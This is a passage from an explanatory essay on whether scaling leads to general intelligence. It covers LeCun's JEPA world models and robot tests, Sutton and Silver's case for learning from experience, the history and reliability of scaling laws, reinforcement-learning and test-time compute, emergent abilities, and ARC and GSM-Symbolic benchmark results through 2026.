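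The predictor and encoder together make up a world model, and LeCun's full plan adds other modules to it. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) included a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for each task. He described reasoning and planning as minimizing energy, a number that is low when an outcome suits the system's objectives. He also wants several levels of prediction, with higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. For example, a person in New York who wants to be in Paris tomorrow plans to get to the airport first and works out the individual footsteps later.

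### What the robots could do

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested the central part of this plan at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the embeddings of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's movements but no rewards or labels for what the robot was trying to do.

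The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It was compared with Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million demonstrations. Each figure is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
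| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, and compared it with V-JEPA 2 in one laboratory. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task and took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, while considering ten times as many candidate actions in each round. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a planner shouldn't waste computation predicting pixels, although there were few trials and Cosmos's developers had not designed it to control a robot.

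The system needed human help, however. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot pictures of two intermediate steps, one with the object in its grip and one with the object near its destination. The higher levels of LeCun's architecture are meant to choose such steps, but he has not yet demonstrated this.

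The results also weaken both of his calculations. A million hours of video is more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, yet a four-year-old can pick up boxes easily. Watching a lot of video is evidently not enough, at least with this method and at low resolution. V-JEPA 2 also predicts further ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, much as a language model does with its tokens, and Assran and colleagues report that its errors accumulate as a result.

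Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, reduced this problem at Meta after LeCun had left. They trained the predictor to continue from its own earlier predictions, so that it learned to handle its own mistakes. With two steps of this kind in training, small models often beat large ones at steering a simulated arm around a kitchen appliance. With ten, performance rose steadily with training compute. Reinforcement learning gives language models similar practice, because it trains them on answers they have written themselves.

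RoboJEPA's training data covered 12 kinds of robot and about 15,000 hours of video. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, was tested on a real arm and given only a picture of the finished task. It succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 60%, 30% and 21% for the version with 4 billion. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, which follows written instructions and builds on a model pretrained on images and text. It succeeded at only 5% of grasps and no lifts, but at 53% of attempts at pick-and-place, the hardest task. They warn against a direct comparison, because the models had different training and received their goals in different forms. Still, the result is no evidence that pretraining on language handicaps a robot.

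RoboJEPA also shows that LeCun's architecture depends on scale, so his disagreement with the scaling camp is about what to scale. Its prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew, and no model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations ever succeeded at a simulated task that required pushing an object.

### A text model from AMI Labs

In October 2026, LeCun published a result from AMI Labs about a model trained only on text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) examines how closely a text model and a vision model agree on which things are similar. Its main test uses 1,024 pictures, each with a matching text. For each pair, the test finds the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest texts according to the text model, then counts how many pairs appear in both lists.

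Balestriero and LeCun's JEPA had 109 million parameters and learned from the texts that accompany 940 million web images. It matched an average of 1.8 neighbors out of ten, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times as large, matched 1.5. Chance would give about 0.1. They attribute the result to the training pairs. Their model learned to give similar embeddings to two descriptions of the same scene, whereas a language model learns to continue one document, including its incidental wording. On the same texts, the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, or 42 times fewer.

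In *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), a JEPA of the same size trained on Wikipedia also beat every language model in the comparison, the largest of which had 284 billion parameters. The advantage over ordinary language models therefore doesn't seem to depend on captions being unusually visual.

This supports LeCun's criticism of next-token prediction but weakens his criticism of text. If a small network can recover part of the visual world's structure from sentences alone, text holds more information about the world than his comparison with a child suggests. But the test is narrow, because a model can match a vision model on which scenes are alike without being able to answer a question about any of them. The mathematical part of the work also leaves out predictors that take actions into account, which robots need.

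LeCun has indicated that AMI Labs could be about five years away from a product, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that says it disagrees with him about language models.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton would want a machine to act on the world as well as watch it. In "Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver argued that AI was leaving a period in which it learned mainly from human data, and that high-quality human data was running out. They illustrated their earlier objection to imitation with the example of a machine trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago, which might explain motion by spirits. A machine trained on the thought of 300 years ago would instead use Newton's mechanics. To get further, they argued, a machine has to make predictions, act on them and see them fail.

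Silver and Sutton described four changes. Agents would have one stream of experience lasting months or years instead of short, separate conversations. They would interact with the world through sensors, software and machines as well as by exchanging text with people. Their rewards would come from measured results. They would plan with a world model that predicts the effects of their actions, and their reasoning might not resemble human language.

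The change in rewards matters most to Silver and Sutton's argument. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of answers, and a rater judges a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would rather base the reward on results, such as what someone who has eaten the cake thinks of it. Raters can't reward a good idea they fail to recognize, which limits what a system can learn from ratings but not from results. Silver and Sutton suggested letting a user state the overall aim and having the system work out which measurements serve it. Someone who wants to get fitter might have an agent that learns from their resting heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps.

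The chief example in David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is DeepMind's AlphaProof. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced some 100 million more by trial and error. A proof-checking program tested each one, so no person had to judge whether it was correct.

Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his September 2025 conversation with Patel, he said that language models have no goal in this sense. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was one, Sutton answered that it doesn't count, because a prediction about a fixed text changes nothing in the world.

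Sutton also said that a language model learns what a person would say, which differs from learning what will happen. An agent that expects a door to open when pushed can push it and learn from the result. A model that writes "the door opens" gets no such correction, and its parameters don't change even if the user reports that the door stayed shut. Patel replied that pretraining could at least supply a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton doubted this too, arguing that without a goal or a way to check what is true, what the model starts with isn't knowledge of anything.

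AlphaProof is an awkward example for anyone who takes that last step, because its network studied human mathematics before it learned by trial and error. A network that starts from random numbers would almost never find a proof of a hard theorem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero could learn without human games because even a game between two random players produces a win to learn from.

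LeCun and Sutton also disagree about the importance of reward. LeCun has long compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from observation is the bulk and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top, because a reward gives a learner little information. One second of video offers thousands of things to predict, while a long game of Go ends in a single win or loss. Sutton thinks reward gives the learner its goal, and that predictions have no purpose without a goal.

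### How much of this today's models already do

Supporters of scaling reply that these criticisms apply to the language models of 2020. Current models also train on images and video, and developers then train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check.

The part of the reply about images answers LeCun's November claim directly, since a model trained on video has not learned from text alone. It answers his wider claim only if predicting images teaches a model how things behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, finds that the leading video generators have a poor grasp of physics and that those with more realistic pictures don't grasp it better. But it reports that robotics has moved toward single networks that produce both future frames and actions, so researchers have not given up on predicting pixels. *Atlas* (2026)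 describes a generative model trained from the start on text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs, which built the model, finds that it improves with training compute and expects robots to plan with such models. LeCun's method currently has the better evidence for efficient planning, but the failure of today's video generators doesn't prove that larger ones will fail in the same way.

Trial-and-error training answers more of Sutton's criticism. A model that writes a program, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again has a goal and learns from consequences. Sutton conceded to Patel that a system looking for a proof can have the goal of finding it. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because its consequences can be calculated from the assumptions, whereas the physical world has to be learned.

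The distinction matters because some kinds of feedback take much longer to get than others. A proof checker can check 100 million attempts quickly, while a single robot that took one minute per attempt would need 190 years. A fitness plan may take months to show a result. Thousands of robots could share the work, and a good world model would let an agent practice in simulation, which is one reason Silver and Sutton want agents to have such a model. Until world models are accurate, learning from experience will be fastest in the areas where language models already do it.

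Sutton's complaint that models stop learning after training also applies to V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA, whose parameters don't change while the robot works. LeCun's group at NYU has started working on this problem. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and others that adjusts during planning when something doesn't match what it learned, such as an object that is lighter than expected.

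## Do the gains from scale continue?

Critics and supporters of scale agree that larger networks trained on more data have so far made better predictions, but they disagree about how long this will last. Since 2017, researchers have measured the gains, first from adding training data, then from scaling whole language models, and since 2024 from scaling reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

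### The first measurements

While working at Baidu, Amodei noticed how regularly speech recognition improved with scale. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the effect in four fields in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading networks for each field on parts of a dataset, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the network size that did best on each part. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

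In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

The number of training examples is m, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in m cuts the error by the same percentage, and a larger b means a bigger cut.

| Task | b | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
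| Translation | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting text one character at a time | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting text one word at a time | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Language, which OpenAI later bet on, needed by far the most data for each gain. Theory had suggested that b should be 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues measured smaller values, which they could neither explain nor find a way to raise. A better architecture or training method lowered the whole curve but left its slope unchanged. On the largest subsets of the data, some networks did worse than the curve predicted until better tuning closed much of the gap. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a disappointing result from a large training run reflects a limit of scaling or poor tuning.

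Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI then studied transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), training models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply. The trend for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, while large changes in the network's shape, such as making it shallower and wider, had little effect. The models trained only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but their loss on books and Wikipedia articles fell in parallel, so they were evidently learning more than the quirks of one dataset.

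### What a thousand times more compute buys

GPT-3 tested whether the trend would go on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, describes eight versions with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Their losses continued the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. *The Scaling Hypothesis* writes out the fitted formula:

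loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The loss is per token. The first row of the table is for a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and the third is for a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

| Training compute, in petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
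|---|---|---|
| 3.64 | 2.42 | 11.2 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 3.64 million | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| 6.8 billion | 0.87 | 2.4 |

The curve is regular enough to be useful for planning, but each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 10%. A thousandfold increase lowers it by 28%, and halving it takes about 1.9 million times the compute (2^(1/0.048)).

Losses are easy to misread because some researchers report them in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, and others in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. *The Scaling Hypothesis* states that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the 3.3 is in bits, since it is the base-2 logarithm of 10, and GPT-2's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. The 1.73 is almost certainly in nats, because Kaplan and colleagues used nats and the GPT-3 formula continues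 their curve. GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.3, so GPT-3's was about 25% lower. Even this figure is rough, since OpenAI probably tested the two models on different text.

The units also matter for Branwen's estimate that matching people at prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits per token. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their text, so this is about 0.58 bits per character, lower than the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people. The texts differ, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 predicted better than a person, but it suggests that the gap behind Branwen's estimate may not have existed.

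### Smaller models and more text

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3, but both models were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

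*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so on a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Performance suffers if the model is too small to represent what is in the text, or so large that the budget covers too little text. The DeepMind group trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters. For each of nine fixed budgets, they tried a range of model sizes and found the one with the lowest loss. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter.

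DeepMind's researchers traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training programs normally reduce it gradually so that a run ends with small adjustments. The earlier study used the same long schedule for every run, so the loss it measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the schedule had been set to end there. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later work that found other causes, including that the earlier study left some parameters out of its count. The paper also confirms DeepMind's advice.

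To test the advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023. Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. The test compared only two large models, and DeepMind trained them slightly differently in other ways, but those minor differences are unlikely to explain such a broad advantage.

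### A floor under the loss

A pure power law falls toward zero, but a language model's loss cannot, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas would have to fail, and a contradiction between two of them suggested where. If the amount of training text grew as slowly as they advised, the loss predicted by their law for compute would soon fall below the lowest loss possible under their law for data. The two curves crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and GPT-3's training compute was already within that range.

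DeepMind's correction mostly removes the contradiction. If data grows as C^0.5, the law for data allows the loss to fall as C^(−0.0475), since 0.095 × 0.5 = 0.0475. That is nearly the C^(−0.050) predicted by the law for compute. The apparent limit came largely from training large models on too little data.

Hoffmann and colleagues also put a floor into the formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, estimated at 1.69 nats per token. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third by training on a finite amount of text.

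DeepMind's estimates of the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colors of dots on a published graph (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They fitted the same formula to these results and got a floor of 1.82. One of the lead researchers confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the published paper made the errors worse. The faulty constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods had given about 20. The corrected constants also give about 20, so the practical advice still holds.

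With the corrected constants, the formula shows what was wrong with Gopher. These losses are estimates from the formula, in nats per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

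Chinchilla's loss can never halve, because half of it, 0.99, is far below the floor. The part above the floor, about 0.16, can be halved with seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens, or 49 times the compute. This is far less than the 1.9 million times in the GPT-3 formula, because halving this part removes much less loss than halving the total.

Nobody can observe the floor directly, though. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.23 above it using DeepMind's original constants, before rounding, and about 0.16 above it using the corrected ones. Correcting an error in the fitting program therefore reduced the estimated remaining gain by almost a third.

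### The forecast for GPT-4

An accurate forecast is stronger evidence for a scaling trend than a curve fitted to finished runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that the company's researchers made soon after the main training run began, without using any results from it. They fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

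OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best evidence that pretraining gains can continue predictably, in this case over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. These forecasts worked well for most groups of problems, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

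### How far a fit can be trusted

One successful forecast doesn't mean the next will succeed. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of published results, including the data recovered from DeepMind's graph, and looked for other curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard one. They then compared the curves at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most pessimistic curve required between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss.

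This happens because, over a limited range, a curve that falls steeply toward a high floor looks much like one that falls gently toward a low floor. Some of the spread came from fitting programs that missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit and still differed 75-fold.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's success. Loss curves are so flat that a small error in the predicted loss means a huge error in the estimated compute. In the GPT-3 formula, using 75 times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 19%. A laboratory can therefore predict the loss of its next model fairly well and still have little idea how much compute it will need to reach a particular loss several models later.

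A scaling law also depends on the conditions under which researchers measured it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model because different conditions can give different slopes. A scaling law can't predict whether there will be enough text to continue the curve, whether someone will find a better architecture, or which new abilities a lower loss will bring.

### Running out of text

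DeepMind's correction made text more important, because a larger model now needed proportionally more of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) forecast that training sets would become about as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The revised version estimated that stock at roughly 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use.

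At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 86,000 times as many as GPT-3 took. But estimates of the stock vary, and LeCun's upper figure for public text is 30 trillion tokens. With a tenth of the text, the model would also be a tenth of the size, so the limit on compute falls a hundredfold to 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, only about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

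Developers may reach the limit sooner because they often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterward. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This produced a better small model that was cheap to use.

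Progress could continue even if developers run out of new text. A 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff found that training a model on the same text up to four times was almost as useful as training it on new text, but the benefit of further repetition faded. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that developers could also generate text with models, transfer what models learn from other kinds of data, or find methods that learn more from each token. Generated data is most useful where a program can check it, as with AlphaProof's formal proofs. In history or biography, a model trained on its own unchecked writing may repeat its mistakes.

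### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The following month, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he compared data to a fossil fuel and said there was only one internet.

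OpenAI released Orion, then its largest model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was clearly better than GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, it scored 36.7%, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%. But o3-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 87.3%. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

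Critics took this as the wall that Marcus had predicted, but the scaling laws would also predict a smaller gain from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4, because the increase in compute was smaller. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had used about 65 times as much as GPT-3. In the GPT-3 formula, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by only about 10%. Outsiders don't know GPT-4.5's loss, so they can't check whether it followed the scaling laws. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the laws had failed, but good evidence that scaling up pretraining had become a worse investment than training models to reason.

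### New quantities to scale

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains that led to correct answers. The company published graphs showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily as the compute for reinforcement learning multiplied, and that it also rose as the model used more test-time compute on each problem.

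A laboratory can also use test-time compute to ask the same question many times. GPT-4o had solved 12% of the AIME problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new training and longer reasoning, and repeating the question added less for each extra unit of compute.

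OpenAI's graphs had no absolute amounts of compute on them. The first large public measurement for reinforcement learning came in October 2025 from Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, many of them at Meta, in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs". They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods, mostly on mathematics problems, and found that results followed an S-shaped curve:

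score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1, it scores 40% when C equals M, 56% with ten times as much compute, and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. More training of the same kind could then add at most 0.4 percentage points.

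Some changes to the method only helped a model approach its ceiling faster, while others raised the ceiling. A larger model had a higher ceiling, as did a model that could write longer chains of reasoning. Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half. Such a prediction can help a laboratory decide whether to finish a run, but it extends the curve only twofold, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended a curve ten-thousandfold. The ceiling also applies only to a particular model and set of problems, so it doesn't show where the gains from reinforcement learning in general will stop.

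### What the new curves cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in "How Well Does RL Scale?" (2025) that supporters had paid too little attention to the horizontal axes of such graphs. He read OpenAI's graphs as showing that raising o1's AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much test-time compute, or about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He estimated that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase in compute to match the gain from one generation of GPT models, which had taken roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

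He thinks the early gains seemed to need little extra compute because laboratories had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes up 0.1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten adds less than 1% to the total. Once it makes up half, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's figures for Grok 4, released in July 2025, suggested that reinforcement learning already made up about half of that model's training compute. Test-time compute has a different drawback, because a developer pays for pretraining once but for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

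Ord's figures come from one model's results on one contest, and a score that can't exceed 100% is an awkward measure of progress. Better methods can also produce the same result with less compute. A developer can use long, compute-heavy reasoning to find correct answers, then train the next model on them, so some of the compute used at test time leads to a lasting improvement. His main point still holds for any fixed method. The new curves, like the old ones, rise steadily only when compute multiplies, and laboratories have already made most of the early increases, when multiplying compute was cheap.

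### Compute growth and the position in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, compute grows a thousandfold in about four and a half years. The 49-fold increase that would halve the distance to DeepMind's floor would take about two and a half years, but each such increase also requires seven times as much text.

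Training compute has not grown smoothly from one model to the next. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was gaining more from reinforcement learning than from a larger pretraining run. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary.

Models have continued to improve since then. In February 2026, Amodei reported regular gains from reinforcement learning, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 followed in September. The general slowdown that critics described in 2024 has therefore not happened. Sutskever's narrower claim, that pretraining alone no longer brings the largest gains, has held up much better. Developers now combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and no published formula covers all three.

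In another 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It found that electricity and chip production were the tightest limits. At 20 tokens per parameter, even 300 trillion tokens of human text would be enough for only about a seventh of that computation. To use the rest well, a laboratory would need other data, more reinforcement learning, or a method that learns more from the same text.

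## Does better prediction become general intelligence?

Scaling laws predict only loss, so the strong scaling hypothesis also depends on the claim that a network which gets better at predicting text gets better at most intellectual tasks.

Language models that predict text better also tend to score higher on ordinary tests. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the loss of about 30 public language models with their average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The results lay almost on a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would be perfect. But people write a great deal about these subjects, and critics expected the relationship not to hold for problems unlike anything in the training data.

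### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 provided the first strong evidence that prediction could produce a more general skill. OpenAI's researchers gave the model worked examples of a task in the prompt, without further training, and compared its eight sizes. The table shows results from two of their tests for five of the sizes.

| Parameters | Trivia questions answered correctly | Two-digit sums answered correctly |
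|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7% | 2% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 5% |
| 6.7 billion | 52% | 12% |
| 13 billion | 58% | 56% |
| 175 billion | 71% | 100% |

The largest model also got 80% of three-digit sums right. To check whether it had memorized the answers, the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes often looked like a failure to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting to calculate. But it got only about 9% of five-digit sums right, and a model that had fully learned column addition would have done much better. GPT-3 was therefore somewhere between Branwen's two possibilities, a table of answers and a general procedure.

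### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Trivia scores rose steadily with size, while addition hardly improved until 13 billion parameters and then rose sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On the exam questions of MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. If many abilities appear this way, a laboratory can't know what its next model will be able to do, even if it forecasts the loss accurately.

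Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer wrong, and each tenfold increase in its size halves that chance. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

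| Relative size | Chance of getting a digit right | Average digits right, out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers on 200 questions would see roughly none from the two smallest models and conclude that the ability appeared at size 100. Counting correct digits instead would show the largest gain between the first two models, before the apparent jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-3's arithmetic, where progress looked smooth once they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing metrics. The team also made image networks appear to gain abilities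 suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, a possibility Wei and colleagues had raised themselves. But a bank needs every digit of an account number, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. The metric also doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of various sizes and found that those with equal loss had about equal ability, regardless of size. On some tests, including MMLU, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother metrics. Better prediction did lead to ability on those tests, but the early part of the curve showed no sign of it.

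### ARC, from 2019 to 2026

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure how a system handles problems it has not practiced, and for five years they were the best evidence for critics of scaling. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored over 75%, and 87.5% with far more test-time compute. This gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, after scaling up pretraining had barely raised scores.

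According to The Decoder, laboratories then began tuning their systems to ARC's logic. The ARC Prize foundation released two harder versions. The scores from late 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the first ARC-AGI-3 score comes from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | Released | Early score of a leading model | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
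| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43% | 100% |

Small systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the foundation's contest for programs that run offline rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest result to explain away, because a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it in September, using on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Astra wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand, recording where each object was and the required order of moves.

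A model's score on one ARC test can also be a poor guide to its score on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a smaller rival, Inkling 2 Small, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Some of that gap may come from the software around the models, but it is still a reason to be cautious about treating a high score on familiar kinds of puzzles as evidence of general ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built puzzle sets lose value once developers produce training data aimed at them. The same could happen to games, which also differ from much of life in having fixed rules and a definite goal.

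### Arithmetic with the numbers changed

Other critics suspected that models recognized test questions instead of working them out. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions and usually fell a little. It fell much more when they added an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

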